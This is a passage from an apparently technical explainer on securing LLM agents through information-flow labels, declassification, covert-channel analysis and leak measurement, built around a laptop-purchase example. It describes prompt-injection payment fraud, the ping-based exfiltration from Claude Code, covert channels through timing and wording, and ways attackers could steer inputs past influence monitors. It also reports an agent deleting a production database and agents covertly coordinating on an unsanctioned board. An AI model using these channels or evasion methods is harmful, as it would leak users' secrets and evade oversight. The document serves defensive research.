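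The utility figures are imprecise because they come from only 16 tasks. Without attacks, the 95% confidence intervals are about ±19 to ±27 points, so the difference between Randori and CaMeL without policies means little. Randori's advantage over CaMeL with policies is clearer under attack, where Randori completed 65% of tasks with GPT-5.2 and CaMeL completed 30%. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and in a less strict form, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

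Under one of the relaxed policies, Randori's tool for scheduling a payment requires only a trusted amount, whereas its tool for immediate payments requires a trusted recipient. A plan that took the amount from the buyer's request and the account number from the supplier's email could schedule the fraudulent payment for the laptops without failing a check. The noninterference theorem would still hold, because the account number would correctly be labeled untrusted. The theorem guarantees that labels are accurate, but the company still has to check the recipient's label before scheduling a payment.

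### One proof and several agents

The company could write its coordinator, reader, ledger and payments agents as a single LLMbda program, with a forked conversation for each. The theorem holds for every program in the language, so it would cover all four agents and everything they pass to one another. A proof about one harness can't guarantee more than this for a group of agents, and even this requires one operator to run them all in the same interpreter.

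If each agent runs in its own interpreter, the theorem applies to each agent separately and assumes that its inputs arrive with the right labels. A proof about the reader's harness does not guarantee that the coordinator's harness will keep the untrusted label on the reader's summary. When Peters-Gill and colleagues connected agents that CaMeL protected individually, an attack succeeded because one agent's untrusted data became the next agent's trusted instruction.

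Termination is also a problem in a group of agents. A proof about one agent can ignore the bit that leaks when a run stops, but in a group another agent is usually waiting for the answer. Suppose a label check stops the ledger agent for a reason that depends on the ceiling. The coordinator waits, gives up, and tells the supplier that the company needs another day. This message carries a public label because the coordinator has read nothing secret, even though the message depends on the ceiling. If the coordinator then tries a different question, it acts like CaMeL's retry loop, and the bound for a single run no longer limits what the supplier can learn.

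The company can represent the supplier's sales agent in the proof as a function that turns the company's messages into replies. The theorem holds for every program, so it holds for any such function, however hostile. The ceiling would be safe from the sales agent as long as the company's messages were the agent's only source of information, but a proof about the company's harness cannot establish that they are. The proof also does not protect the supplier's own secrets, such as its lowest price, once the company's agents have received them.

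## Releasing secrets and accepting outside data on purpose

Strict noninterference would make the purchase impossible. The coordinator could not make an offer that depends on the ceiling or turn down a quotation for being too high. The company could not pay an emailed invoice, because an outsider wrote the amount on it. To do business, the company has to make two kinds of deliberate exception. Declassification lowers a confidentiality label so that data may go out, and endorsement raises an integrity label so that the company may act on data from a less trusted source.

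An attacker may be able to use an approved exception for something the company never intended, so a list of approved exceptions does not by itself guarantee security. Most of the theory since 2001 therefore concerns the conditions under which a system may release or accept data.

### What, who, where and when

In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort release policies by four questions: what information a system releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when. They suggest the same questions apply to endorsement. The company might answer them as follows.

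| Question | Releasing something about the ceiling | Accepting something from an email |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Only whether a quotation is within the ceiling | Only the amount, never the account number |
| Who? | Only the buyer, who owns the ceiling | Only the finance department |
| Where? | Only in the routine that compares the two figures | Only in the routine that checks an invoice against its order |
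| When? | Only after the supplier has sent a written quotation | Only after code has verified the supplier's signature |

The first question has an exact form. Let h be the ceiling, l the other input, and r(h, l) the fact that the company is willing to reveal. The policy requires

obs(h, l) = obs(h′, l) whenever r(h, l) = r(h′, l).

Suppose r is the answer to "is $62,000 within the ceiling?" The supplier must not be able to distinguish a ceiling of $55,000 from one of $60,000, or $63,000 from $65,000, because r is the same for both ceilings in each pair. It is allowed to distinguish $60,000 from $65,000, because r differs. Noninterference is the special case in which r is always the same.

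The definition compares information and ignores its form, so a policy can permit more than its writer intended. Suppose the company permits the release of "95% of the ceiling", thinking that this hides the real figure. The 95% figure determines the ceiling, so the policy also permits the coordinator to send the ceiling itself. Sabelfeld and Sands similarly warn that a policy allowing the release of an encrypted secret may in effect allow the release of the secret, because the definition ignores how hard the encryption is to reverse.

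A policy may specify one aspect of a release and leave another unspecified. In one of their examples, a shop may reveal up to four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. The policy doesn't specify who chooses the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number. The supplier could work out the company's ceiling in the same way by sending a series of quotations, since it chooses the figure that the company compares with the ceiling.

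A permitted release should also not excuse other leaks, a principle Sabelfeld and Sands call non-occlusion. They describe a naive definition that counts a program as secure if, for any two runs, either the observer sees no difference or at least one run declassifies something. A coordinator could meet this definition by giving the supplier one approved yes-or-no answer and then sending it the entire ledger. An auditor who passes a log because it contains a signed approval makes the same mistake.

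### Who steers the release

Zdancewic and Myers (2001), in *Robust Declassification*, addressed the danger that an attacker might take control of a legitimate release. A release is robust if an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only watches. Let a₀ stand for watching and a for any other behaviour. Then, for all h, h′ and a,

if obs(h, a₀) = obs(h′, a₀), then obs(h, a) = obs(h′, a).

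In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic illustrate this with a program that copies a secret z into a public variable if a flag x is true. An attacker who can set x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can overwrite z with a different secret controls what it releases, so the release is robust only against an attacker who can do neither.

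The yes-or-no answer about the ceiling fails this test. Suppose the supplier would ordinarily quote $58,000, and treat that as its passive behaviour.

| The supplier quotes | Answer if the ceiling is $60,000 | Answer if the ceiling is $65,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $58,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $62,000 | No | Yes |

The supplier can't tell the two ceilings apart with the ordinary quotation but can with the higher quotation, so it has learned something by changing its behaviour. Showing this takes four runs, whereas two are enough to show a violation of noninterference. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) was the first paper to express robust declassification as a property of four runs.

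By contrast, a coordinator that answers every quotation with 95% of the ceiling is robust. The supplier can work out the ceiling by dividing the answer by 0.95, but can do nothing to make the coordinator reveal more. Robustness allows any leak that the attacker cannot influence, so the company also needs a policy on what it releases.

Few negotiations could be robust in the strict sense, because each side responds to the other's proposals. Myers and colleagues therefore let a program endorse untrusted data before using it to decide on a release. This gives a weaker guarantee, called qualified robustness, which ignores any influence the attacker has through the endorsed value. If the company endorses the quotation, it lets the supplier choose the figure in the question, but not which secret to compare it with.

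### A bid made from somebody else's bid

Earlier rules of this kind put no limit on how secret the endorsed data could be. To see why that matters, suppose the company invites sealed bids from two suppliers, A and B. Both trust the company's comparison code to act for them, and neither may see the other's bid before the result. To be safe, the company gives both bids the secrecy formula A ∧ B, so releasing either bid requires the authority of both suppliers. The agents then do the following.

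1. A's sales agent bids $58,700.
2. B's sales agent bids "$100 less than the lowest other bid".
3. The company's reader agent, which has both messages, records B's bid as $58,600.
4. Trusted code endorses both bids, compares them, and announces that B has won at $58,600.

A naive rule might let only trusted code endorse or release data, and let it release only results computed from endorsed data. The exchange follows that rule. It also respects the labels, because the reader has put a number derived from A's secret into a field that is just as secret. Even so, B was able to beat a bid without seeing it and to choose the margin.

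The exchange adapts an example by Cecchetti and colleagues, in which Bob's software sets his bid to Alice's plus one. They compare it to an attack on malleable encryption, in which someone turns an encrypted message into a related one without being able to read it. Language models make this kind of bid easier because B needs no access to the software that handles the bids. B can describe a calculation on data it has never seen in an ordinary sentence, and a model may carry it out.

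Cecchetti and colleagues prevent this with transparent endorsement, under which code may endorse data only if the parties who supplied it could have read it. They call the combination with robust declassification nonmalleable information flow. Their two conditions are easiest to compare in the notation of disjunction-category labels. Let the data have secrecy formula S and integrity formula I, both of which also reflect whatever influenced the decision to perform the operation. Trusted code may then

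- lower the secrecy from S to S′ only if S′ ∧ I implies S;
- raise the integrity from I to I′ only if I implies I′ ∨ S.

Code may release data only if the data has enough integrity and, symmetrically, may endorse data only if the data is not too secret. B's bid has I = B and S = A ∧ B. Raising its integrity to I′ = A ∧ B would require B to imply A ∧ B, which is false, so the code must not endorse the bid.

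Oddly, the remedy is to make the bids less secret. If A's bid has the secrecy formula A and B's has B, the second condition for B's bid becomes "B implies (A ∧ B) ∨ B", which is true. The reader's trick now fails at step 3, because a number derived from A's bid cannot be put in a field that B may read. In practice the company would give each bid to a separate reader, and B's reader would find no price in the message.

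*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) restates these properties as limits on an attacker. A program has a given property if, for every real attacker, some weaker "ideal" attacker could have produced the same behaviour and leaks. The properties differ in what the ideal attacker may do.

| Property | May it read public data? | What may it do to untrusted data? |
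|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | No | Nothing |
| Robust declassification | Yes | Nothing |
| Transparent endorsement | No | Replace it with values of its own |
| Nonmalleable information flow | Yes | Replace it with values of its own |

A real attacker can also transform data it cannot read, as B did. No ideal attacker could reproduce B's win in general, because it would need to know A's bid to choose $58,600 itself.

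This definition depends only on observable behaviour. If the comparison code ignored the bids and always gave the same answer, it would satisfy the new definition but violate the 2017 one, which treats each endorsement itself as an event.

Kanniwadi and Myers also prove that, for programs that pass their type checker, it is enough to consider attackers who act only through the statements that declassify or endorse data. A reviewer can therefore concentrate on those few statements. The machine-checked proof covers a small language with no AI model in it, so an agent's harness would need its own proof. The result is still a good reason to write every exception as an explicit statement in code.

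### Relaxing one half of a label

LLMbda, the agent language described in the previous section, has such a statement for integrity. Its *endorse* construct takes a value and a target label. The result has

new label = pc ⊔ ⟨integrity of the target, secrecy of the value⟩,

where pc is the program-counter label. The value keeps its secrecy, so a program cannot release a secret by pretending to endorse it. Nor can a program make data trusted in a branch that it entered because of something an outsider wrote.

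Garby and colleagues describe an agent that sorts email. A quarantined model reads a message and picks a category, and the program maps the answer to a fixed list before endorsing it. The agent then uses the category as the subject line of its reply, a field that requires trusted data. With eight categories, an attacker can choose among eight subject lines but cannot write their own. The company could treat the choice among three approved suppliers the same way.

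The remaining guarantee is insulated noninterference. It assumes that every label has two independent parts, integrity and secrecy. For an observer who ignores integrity, the noninterference theorem still holds, whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted inputs and whatever the program endorses. If a plan endorses an account number from an email, the company may pay a thief, but the endorsement cannot reveal the ceiling to the supplier.

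The theorem also holds with the two parts swapped, so that a construct may release secrets while the integrity guarantee survives. But if a single construct may relax both parts without limit, Garby and colleagues note that their condition becomes vacuous. The company needs both kinds of exception, since it endorses a quotation and then uses it to release an answer about the ceiling. The conditions for nonmalleable information flow settle how the two exceptions interact, which insulation doesn't, but nobody has yet proved those conditions for LLMbda.

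Garby and colleagues describe a way to stop endorsements from multiplying, by preventing endorsed code from creating code that contains further endorsements. Without such a restriction, an over-permissive planner can endorse without limit. The labels would then no longer protect the account, even though the theorem would still protect the ceiling.

### Norms for talking to outsiders

Sabelfeld and Sands considered adding "why" to their four questions but decided against it, because the reason for a release is part of an application's design, which comes before any code. For personal information, the reason is often what matters most. In *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum (2010) argued that people care less about restricting the flow of information than about whether it flows appropriately. Her theory, contextual integrity, judges a flow by the norms of the setting where it occurs, and each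 norm has five parameters.

| Parameter | In the purchase |
|---|---|
| Sender | The company's coordinator |
| Recipient | The supplier's sales agent |
| Subject | The receiving clerk |
| Type of information | Work telephone number |
| Transmission principle | Only after the company has placed the order, and only to arrange delivery |

Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, expressed such norms in a logic that can refer to whom the information is about, how it is transmitted, and what has happened before or must happen later. The part of this norm that concerns timing could be written as

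send(coordinator, supplier, m) ∧ contains(m, clerk, phone) → ◆ ordered(supplier),

where ◆ means "at some earlier time". If a message to the supplier contains the clerk's number, the company must already have placed an order with that supplier.

A label such as {Company: Company, Supplier} would let the supplier read the number from the start. The label doesn't record that the number belongs to the clerk, or that the supplier may read it only once the order is placed. A company could write code that changes the label when it places the order, but it would need to write such a rule for every kind of data.

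Labels work better than norms when agents transform data. If the coordinator writes "ring the clerk on the same number as last time, but with a 4 at the end", the sentence inherits the number's label, whereas the norm applies only if something recognises that the sentence contains a telephone number. A sensible design would use both, with labels that record the subject and type of each item so that code can evaluate the norm without interpreting the text. Even then, the company can run this check only when it sends the number, and must rely on the supplier to use it "only to arrange delivery".

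Researchers have begun to test whether agents follow norms of this kind without enforcement. MAGPIE, a 2025 benchmark by Juneja and colleagues, contains 200 tasks in which several agents must cooperate and the private information is relevant, so an agent can't protect the information by ignoring it. Even with explicit instructions not to disclose it, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked up to 50.7% of the sensitive information and GPT-5 up to 35.1%. The tasks included no attacker, so the leaks came from ordinary cooperation. These models are now old, and newer ones may leak less, but a company that gave its coordinator the ceiling and told it not to reveal it would be relying on the kind of instruction that failed to prevent these leaks.

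Abdelnabi and colleagues proposed in 2025 putting firewalls between an agent and the outside agents it talks to. One firewall converts incoming messages into a restricted, task-specific language, which removes free text that could contain an injection or a sales pitch. In the purchase, it might reduce the sales agent's message to a price, a delivery date and a warranty period. Another firewall replaces the user's data with a less specific version that suits the task, so the clerk's diary might become "available on Tuesday afternoon".

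The incoming firewall prepares data for endorsement, and the outgoing firewall declassifies some of the outgoing data. Even if the conversion goes wrong, the restricted language limits the harm because an attacker can choose only among messages it can express. Those messages can still be false. For example, an account field can hold a thief's account number instead of the real one. The protection for outgoing data is formally weaker because the system derives its rules from earlier conversations. If those rules allow too much, the firewall will release data it should have withheld, even if it applies them correctly.

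### Human approval as an endorsement

When a label check fails, many designs let a person decide whether to proceed. Formally, the person's approval is an endorsement by a principal whose decisions the model cannot forge. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that their monitor, APPA, blocks any call that fails a release requirement unless that exact call has been approved. They also prove that a model under an attacker's full control can neither forge an approval nor alter an approved call. They describe this as authorised and audited release, a weaker guarantee than noninterference.

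An approval in APPA covers a single call, so sending the same secret again requires another approval. Prudentia's endorsements cover the data itself, which saves the user work, but one mistaken endorsement can lead to several bad payments.

Neither kind of approval shows that the person decided well. Robust declassification suggests asking how much the attacker controls what the person sees. Suppose the prompt reads "Pay $58,400 to the supplier's updated account?" The word "updated" comes from the thief's email and reached the prompt through two agents. If ordinary code writes the prompt, it can show the requested account next to the one in the supplier file and point out that they differ. The approval then adds a check the agents could not supply, because the person can telephone the supplier.

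These prompts are popular, but there is less evidence than one might expect on how people use them. Wang and colleagues compare them to browser warnings about insecure connections and say that users click through over 90% of those warnings. However, in a large field study from 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through about 70% of them in Chrome but only a third in Firefox, so a warning's design seems to matter a great deal. None of these figures comes from people supervising agents.

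An "always allow" button weakens the endorsement because it also covers later calls, including ones an attacker proposes. Wang and colleagues observe that such permissions accumulate and that no product they examined has a principled way to reduce them. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They trace the deletion to a similar permission, a sandbox setting that gave the agent write access to live systems during development.

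### May a language model judge a release?

A company that doesn't trust tired employees to approve releases may want a second model to do it. Wang and colleagues count 41 published defences, of which 15 rely on a model to judge whether an action matches the user's intent and only nine or ten rely on people.

The main argument for letting a model decide is that many of these decisions depend on meaning. Wang and colleagues oppose the idea, but they give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project directory. Whether this is safe depends on how the user works, so no list of forbidden commands can settle it. Norms of contextual integrity raise the same difficulty, since somebody has to recognise that "the woman who signs for parcels" refers to the receiving clerk. A model can also read every message, whereas people get bored, and a company with thousands of messages a day will not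 find people to do it.

Wang and colleagues object that a judge which reads the attacker's text is open to the same attack as the agent it judges. They cite experiments in which models trained as judges became much less accurate on material unlike their training data, which is the kind of material an attacker would use. They add that a better model would not solve the whole problem, because the user's request often leaves out what the judge needs to know. For example, no model can take into account that the supplier's owner is a relative of the finance director if the buyer never mentioned it.

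They add that none of the 21 products relies on a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, and call this a natural experiment. That argument is weak because companies adopt mechanisms for many reasons. The same survey found no product that offered trust labels, but this is little evidence that labels give no protection.

APPA's preset limits on what a judge may approve offer a compromise, but they are reassuring only if they are narrow. A model could reasonably decide whether the supplier may have the clerk's work number, since the worst outcome is an unwanted phone call. If the limits also allow the model to release the ceiling, one persuasive email may be enough to make it do so.

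A model is also safer with a veto than with the power to approve. If ordinary code has already allowed a release, a second model that can only block it cannot let through any message that the code would have refused. The model may still block legitimate messages, and if it has read the ceiling, its refusals can depend on the ceiling and reveal something about it. It should therefore see only the message and the facts needed to apply the norm, and its decision should carry the label of everything it has read.

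## Leaks through channels the model leaves out

A noninterference proof covers only the observations that its model includes. Suppose the coordinator sends every supplier the same acknowledgement, whatever the ceiling. It replies within two seconds if it can afford the quotation, but takes a minute if it first has to look for other suppliers. A proof about the content of messages still holds because the acknowledgement never changes, but the supplier can tell from the delay whether the coordinator can afford its quotation.

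### Lampson's confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure it will not pass the data to the program's owner. The customer can see bad work in the results, but a leak usually leaves no sign. In the purchase, the program might be a negotiating agent that the company rents from a vendor.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three types:

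- **Storage channels** are places where the program can write and its owner can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as its bill.
- **Covert channels** are not meant to carry information at all. For example, the program can vary the load it puts on a computer, and another program can measure the effect.

(Later writers usually call storage channels covert as well.)

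Storage can be hard to recognise. On a system that locks open files, a program that may only read a file can still signal by opening and closing it, because the program's owner can test whether the file is locked. Lampson thought that restricting the bill's format could reduce its leak to a few bits or tens of bits. Today, a vendor that charges by the token receives such a bill, and a rented agent could report a ceiling of $60,000 by writing 60 extra tokens.

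Forbidding the program to call any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed instead that a confined program may call another only if the customer trusts the second program or confines it too. The same rule would apply to an agent that delegates part of its task. For the remaining channels he proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into them. The system might have to slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity to match what the customer specified. Where that is too inefficient, the customer can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

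All of this requires a list of the channels, but Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Where agents leak

Each of the following could tell the supplier something about the ceiling.

| Channel | Example in the purchase | Lampson's type |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The coordinator takes longer to answer quotations above the ceiling | Covert |
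| Choice of recipient | It approaches an expensive supplier only if the ceiling is above $62,000 | Legitimate |
| Errors and refusals | An order form returns "over budget" | Legitimate |
| Shared files and memory | The sales agent can see whether a draft order exists in a shared folder | Storage |
| Wording | The coordinator writes "thanks" for a low ceiling and "thank you" for a high one | Legitimate |

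Agents' ordinary output is free text, so their legitimate channels can carry far more information than Lampson's bill. An email with five places where either of two phrases would do can encode any of 32 ceilings. PACE, the runtime check by Li and colleagues, searches tool calls for protected values in a fixed set of encodings, but they acknowledge that it misses values that are paraphrased, translated or split into fragments. Unlike PACE, the strict rule for labels covers wording.

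A refusal can leak information even when the security software is working correctly. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a checker that returns only SAFE or BLOCKED, with no explanation, to avoid revealing anything about the protected records. Omitting the explanation removes the most revealing part of a refusal, but each answer can still leak up to one bit.

Researchers list different channels depending on what they set out to study. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examines seven: final outputs, messages between agents, tool arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs, and the files or other artifacts that agents produce. The paper describes this list, which omits timing, as complete for its threat model.

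A single overlooked side effect can be enough to leak data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running *ping*, which tests whether a server responds. An injected instruction could make the agent put secrets into the server's name, and the routine lookup of that name sent them to the attacker. The security model also lacked a channel in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. More generally, agents that can affect anything another agent observes may be able to coordinate covertly without sending a recognisable message.

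### Measuring a leak in bits

If a company can't close a channel, it can ask how much the channel carries. Quantitative information flow answers in bits. Let X be the secret and Y what the observer sees. The older measure uses Shannon's entropy, the average uncertainty about a value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Shannon leakage = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after the observer has seen Y. The other measure, min-entropy leakage, concerns an adversary who gets one guess:

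min-entropy leakage = log₂ (chance of guessing X after seeing Y / chance before).

Both chances assume the best possible guess. Suppose the ceiling is equally likely to be any of the 32 values from $40,000 to $71,000 in steps of $1,000. One coordinator reveals whether the ceiling is at least $56,000. A second states the exact ceiling if it is $68,000 or more, and otherwise reveals only that it is below $68,000.

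| | Shannon leakage | Chance of a correct guess afterwards | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals whether the ceiling is at least $56,000 | 1.00 bit | 6.3% | 1.00 bit |
| States any ceiling of $68,000 or more | 0.79 bits | 15.6% | 2.32 bits |

The second coordinator leaks less by Shannon's measure, but it gives the supplier a much better chance of guessing the ceiling correctly. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) explains that Shannon's measure is an average suited to many uses of a channel, whereas an attacker may see only one or a few outputs.

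A simple bound covers both measures. A deterministic channel with k possible outputs leaks at most

log₂ k bits.

For min-entropy, an observer has one best guess for each of the k possible outputs. None of these guesses was more likely to be right beforehand than the best initial guess, so seeing the output can raise the chance of success at most k-fold. For Shannon's measure, the output has an entropy of at most log₂ k bits and can't reveal more than that. Random choices by the sender don't raise either limit.

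The actual leak depends on what the attacker already expects. In an example from *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010), checking one guess at a random 64-bit password leaks about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits by Shannon's measure, but if the guess is equally likely to be right or wrong, the same check leaks one bit. The company doesn't know what the supplier has heard about its budget, so the bound is the safer figure to design with.

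### Five replies to find the ceiling

A single accept-or-refuse reply has two possible values, so it leaks at most one bit. Identifying one of the 32 possible ceilings takes five bits. Suppose the company's ceiling is $60,000, it accepts any quotation up to that amount, and the supplier may revise its quotation after either answer.

| Quotation | Reply | Ceilings still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $56,000 | Accept | $56,000 to $71,000 (16 values) |
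| $64,000 | Refuse | $56,000 to $63,000 (8 values) |
| $60,000 | Accept | $60,000 to $63,000 (4 values) |
| $62,000 | Refuse | $60,000 and $61,000 |
| $61,000 | Refuse | $60,000 |

Each reply could comply with a release policy that permits exactly that answer, yet together the replies reveal the whole secret. Four replies would not always be enough, because they can distinguish at most 16 possible secrets.

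The company can slow this down by making acceptance binding, so that the first "accept" ends the negotiation. Five quotations then have only six possible outcomes, because the company accepts either one of the five or none. The limit falls from 5 bits to log₂ 6, or about 2.6. This lower limit does not guarantee the company a good price, because the supplier could still start high and come down in small steps, and if it has enough attempts it will sell at or near the ceiling.

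The same arithmetic applies to messages between agents. If a typed field has 8 possible values and an agent sends it 20 times, there are 8²⁰ = 2⁶⁰ possible sequences, so the field carries at most

20 × log₂ 8 = 60 bits.

Whether 60 bits is acceptable depends on the secret. Sixty bits is enough to send the five-bit ceiling twelve times. But if the secret is a random 128-bit access key, an attacker who learns 60 bits still has at most a 2⁻⁶⁸ chance of guessing it correctly, which is negligible.

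But the 60-bit calculation is correct only for the field. If the agent can also choose in which of ten distinguishable minutes to send each message, timing adds up to 20 × log₂ 10, or about 66 bits, which is more than the field carries. The total rises to 126 bits, and the limit on the chance of guessing the key rises from 2⁻⁶⁸ to about one in three.

### Narrower channels and what they cost

Fixed message formats reduce the number of possible outputs. The company might let the coordinator send only a price, a quantity and one of four delivery dates, with ordinary code writing the email around them. This prevents leaks through wording, but the coordinator can no longer ask an unforeseen question, such as whether the laptops come with a British keyboard. A price field with thousands of permitted values can also still carry a lot of information, so code should either calculate the price without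 using the ceiling or restrict it to a few values.

Limiting the number of messages limits the total information leaked. Three accept-or-refuse replies have eight possible sequences, so the supplier's chance of guessing the ceiling correctly is at most 8 in 32, or 25%. However, an honest supplier may run out of attempts just before reaching an agreeable price. The limit must also apply jointly to everyone who might pool their answers, because a supplier could otherwise get three more replies by using a second sales agent under another name.

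If the company batches its replies and sends them all at 5 p.m., the supplier can't tell which took a minute and which took an hour. However, a negotiation of 20 rounds then takes 20 working days. The company must also send something at 5 p.m. even if the coordinator hasn't finished, because a missing reply is another output the supplier can observe. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded in 1975 that the storage and legitimate channels in Lampson's problem could be closed with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to reduce performance unreasonably. Delay matters less for a purchase that takes a week than for a busy computer.

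Batching can also reduce the number of questions. If every supplier submits one sealed quotation and the company announces only whether it accepts the lowest, the announcement reveals at most one bit about the ceiling. However, the company can then no longer bargain.

Free text, images and audio are too varied for this sort of count to give a useful limit. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) therefore proposes a monitor for everything an agent sends out, and measures the remaining capacity by testing how much data a collection of adversarial encoders can get past it. These tests make it possible to compare monitors, but they only measure what those encoders can send, and another encoder might send more.

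### Measuring influence inside a model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests several research directions that would avoid assuming every input influences the output. One is soft labels, which record how much information an output carries about each input. For example, a reply might carry one bit about the ceiling and almost nothing about the clerk's telephone number. Another is to remove or alter an input and measure how the model's actions change. A more ambitious direction is to extend such experiments to the model's internal workings and derive an algorithm that label tracking can handle.

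With soft labels, the company could limit how much the whole purchase reveals about the ceiling, say to two bits. It would have to add up the leaks across messages, because five one-bit replies can together do serious damage even if each is harmless alone. But adding up upper bounds on each leak can greatly overstate the total. In an example with ten channels side by side, *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) gives an upper bound of 0.74 when the true leakage is 0.13.

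Geometric information flow, or GIF, is the most developed attempt to put a number on such a label. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, a paper from Columbia University, start from the fact that a model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. They imagine adding small random noise U, with variance τ, to the embeddings of one passage, such as the supplier's email. The flow from that passage to the next token Y is the mutual information I(U; Y), which is the Shannon leakage about the noise. Since they can't calculate this exactly for a large model, they use

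GIF = ½ log det(Id + τM), with M = JᵀWᵀFWJ and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ.

Id is the identity matrix. J describes how small changes to the passage move the model's internal state, and W converts that state into a score for each possible token. F describes how sensitive the token probabilities p are to those scores. If no small change to the passage affects the probabilities, then M is zero and so is the measured flow.

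Štorek and colleagues prove, with a proof that Lean has checked, that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0.

The last term stands for an error that shrinks faster than τ. The theorem requires the model to behave smoothly near the prompt and covers only tiny changes to that prompt. Replacing "$60,000" with "$65,000" may not be a tiny change, so the theorem doesn't limit what a supplier could learn about the company's ceiling.

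The software doesn't compute GIF either. It estimates a simpler quantity, the sum of M's diagonal entries, from a few random probes. On 150 tokens from AgentDojo runs, the estimates ranked the input tokens by influence in nearly the same order as the exact calculation, with a rank correlation of at least 0.957. The estimated sizes were less reliable, with a relative error of about 36% even at the most precise setting. The estimates are therefore better suited to finding the most influential passage than to enforcing a two-bit budget.

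Štorek and colleagues then tested whether the rankings separate runs with a security violation from runs without one, using the benchmarks' own record of which tokens were injected or private. When they considered the 50 most influential tokens, a randomly chosen violating run scored above a randomly chosen harmless one about 91% of the time on AgentDojo and 92% on MSB, another injection benchmark. Chance would give 50%. The figure was only 75% on AgentDAM, which tests for leaks of private data, the same kind of task as protecting the ceiling.

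In experiments, a model with 0.6 billion parameters could also stand in for one 200 times larger when measuring influence, with almost no loss in detection. This would help a company whose agents run on closed models, but the theorem does not show that a bound for one model holds for another.

### Confident answers and hostile inputs

When a model assigns very high probability to one answer, small changes in its input barely affect its output. Suppose it compares a $62,000 quotation with the $60,000 ceiling and answers "no" with 99.9% probability. For two possible answers, the sensitivity in F is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 250 times smaller here than if both answers were equally likely. GIF may then measure almost no flow, even though the ceiling determined the answer. The theorem remains true because small changes to the ceiling's embedding do have little effect, but those aren't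 the changes the company cares about.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to sensitivity measures in general. They found that in one output in five, Qwen3-8B gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability. They also show how removing an input can mislead. If the prompt contains the ceiling twice, deleting either copy may change nothing.

Sightline instead examines attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Xu and colleagues prove that in a standard transformer, small changes to an input can affect the output only through attention to that input. They also prove that weak attention does not rule out a flow of information from the input to the output. They therefore train their software on labelled examples to identify inputs it can ignore, and set its threshold so that it misses, on average, at most a chosen share of the real flows.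 With that limit set at 1%, the software missed about 1% of them in tests on four models and correctly dismissed 44% to 66% of the inputs that had not influenced the output. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the label creep, and the integrity policy still blocked every attack.

The 1% guarantee assumes that future calls come from the same distribution as the labelled examples, but an attacker has an incentive to supply inputs that don't. The attacker could write an email that repeats its content, or that steers the model towards a confident answer, so that the email's estimated influence is low. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites earlier research on image classifiers in which attackers optimised their inputs to get past learned defences. Štorek and colleagues did not test GIF against an attacker who knew how it worked.

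The risk depends on how the company uses an estimate. It could use one to flag suspicious messages that the labels allow, and a wrong estimate would then cause a missed warning or a false alarm. If it uses the estimate to decide whether to remove the ceiling's label from a reply, an error can reveal the ceiling.

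## Why secure agents can form an insecure system

A proof about one agent's software covers only that agent, and the laptop purchase involves five. In 1988 the computer scientist Daryl McCullough showed that a system can violate noninterference even if each of its components satisfies it. Two components that each hide a secret perfectly on their own can reveal it when connected.

### Two harmless reports

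Suppose the ledger agent and the payments agent each publish an activity report at 5 p.m. Each agent reports only whether the total number of confidential messages it sent and received that day was odd or even. To keep the report from revealing anything, each agent tosses a coin before the deadline and sends one confidential filler message if the coin lands heads.

Each agent on its own satisfies probabilistic noninterference, because the coin makes its report equally likely to be odd or even, whatever confidential messages the agent receives.

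When the two agents are connected, each sends its filler to the other. On some days the finance department also sends the ledger agent a new ceiling, and outsiders should not learn whether it did.

| Filler messages that day | Ledger's report, no new ceiling | Ledger's report, new ceiling | Payments' report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Even (0) | Odd (1) | Even (0) |
| One, in either direction | Odd (1) | Even (2) | Odd (1) |
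| One in each direction | Even (2) | Odd (3) | Even (2) |

The reports agree if finance sent nothing and differ if it sent a new ceiling, so a supplier that reads both knows for certain. A message between the two agents adds one to each total, so the coin tosses cancel out and only the message from finance is left. (McCullough's own example also used odd and even counts.)

The ledger agent's coin toss protects its report only as long as no one else publishes anything that depends on the toss. Sampling protects a language model's replies in the same way. An agent whose replies vary at random may pass every test of its own messages, even if another agent's messages reveal which random choice it made.

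### What makes a component safe to connect

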